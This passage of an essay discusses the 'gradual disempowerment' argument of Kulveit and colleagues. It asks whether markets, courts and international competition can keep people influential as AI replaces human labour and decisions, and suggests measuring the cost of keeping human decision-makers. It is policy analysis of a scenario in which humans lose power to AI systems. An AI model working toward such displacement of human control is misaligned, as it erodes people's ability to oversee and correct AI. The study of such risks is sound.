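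Markets serve people only as far as people have money to spend. People who own shares could keep their influence after wages fell, but most people own few or none. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge (2025), which argues that owning capital may not be enough to keep influence during rapid growth. England's landowners started the industrial revolution rich and still lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it over several generations and few of them ended up poor, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

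Courts can stop a government or company that breaks the law, but they usually need a plaintiff who has suffered a definite harm. Gradual disempowerment could result entirely from lawful decisions, such as a thousand companies each replacing some of their staff with AI. A court could do little about that unless legislators first passed a law against it.

Even if all three forces held AI back in one country, they could still fail if its rivals carried on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up as those where people have the least influence. The strength of this competitive pressure depends on how much a country would lose by keeping people in charge. A government could start to measure that loss now by keeping human decision-makers in some offices while similar offices automate. It could then compare the offices' costs, errors and how often each changes a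 decision after a citizen objects.
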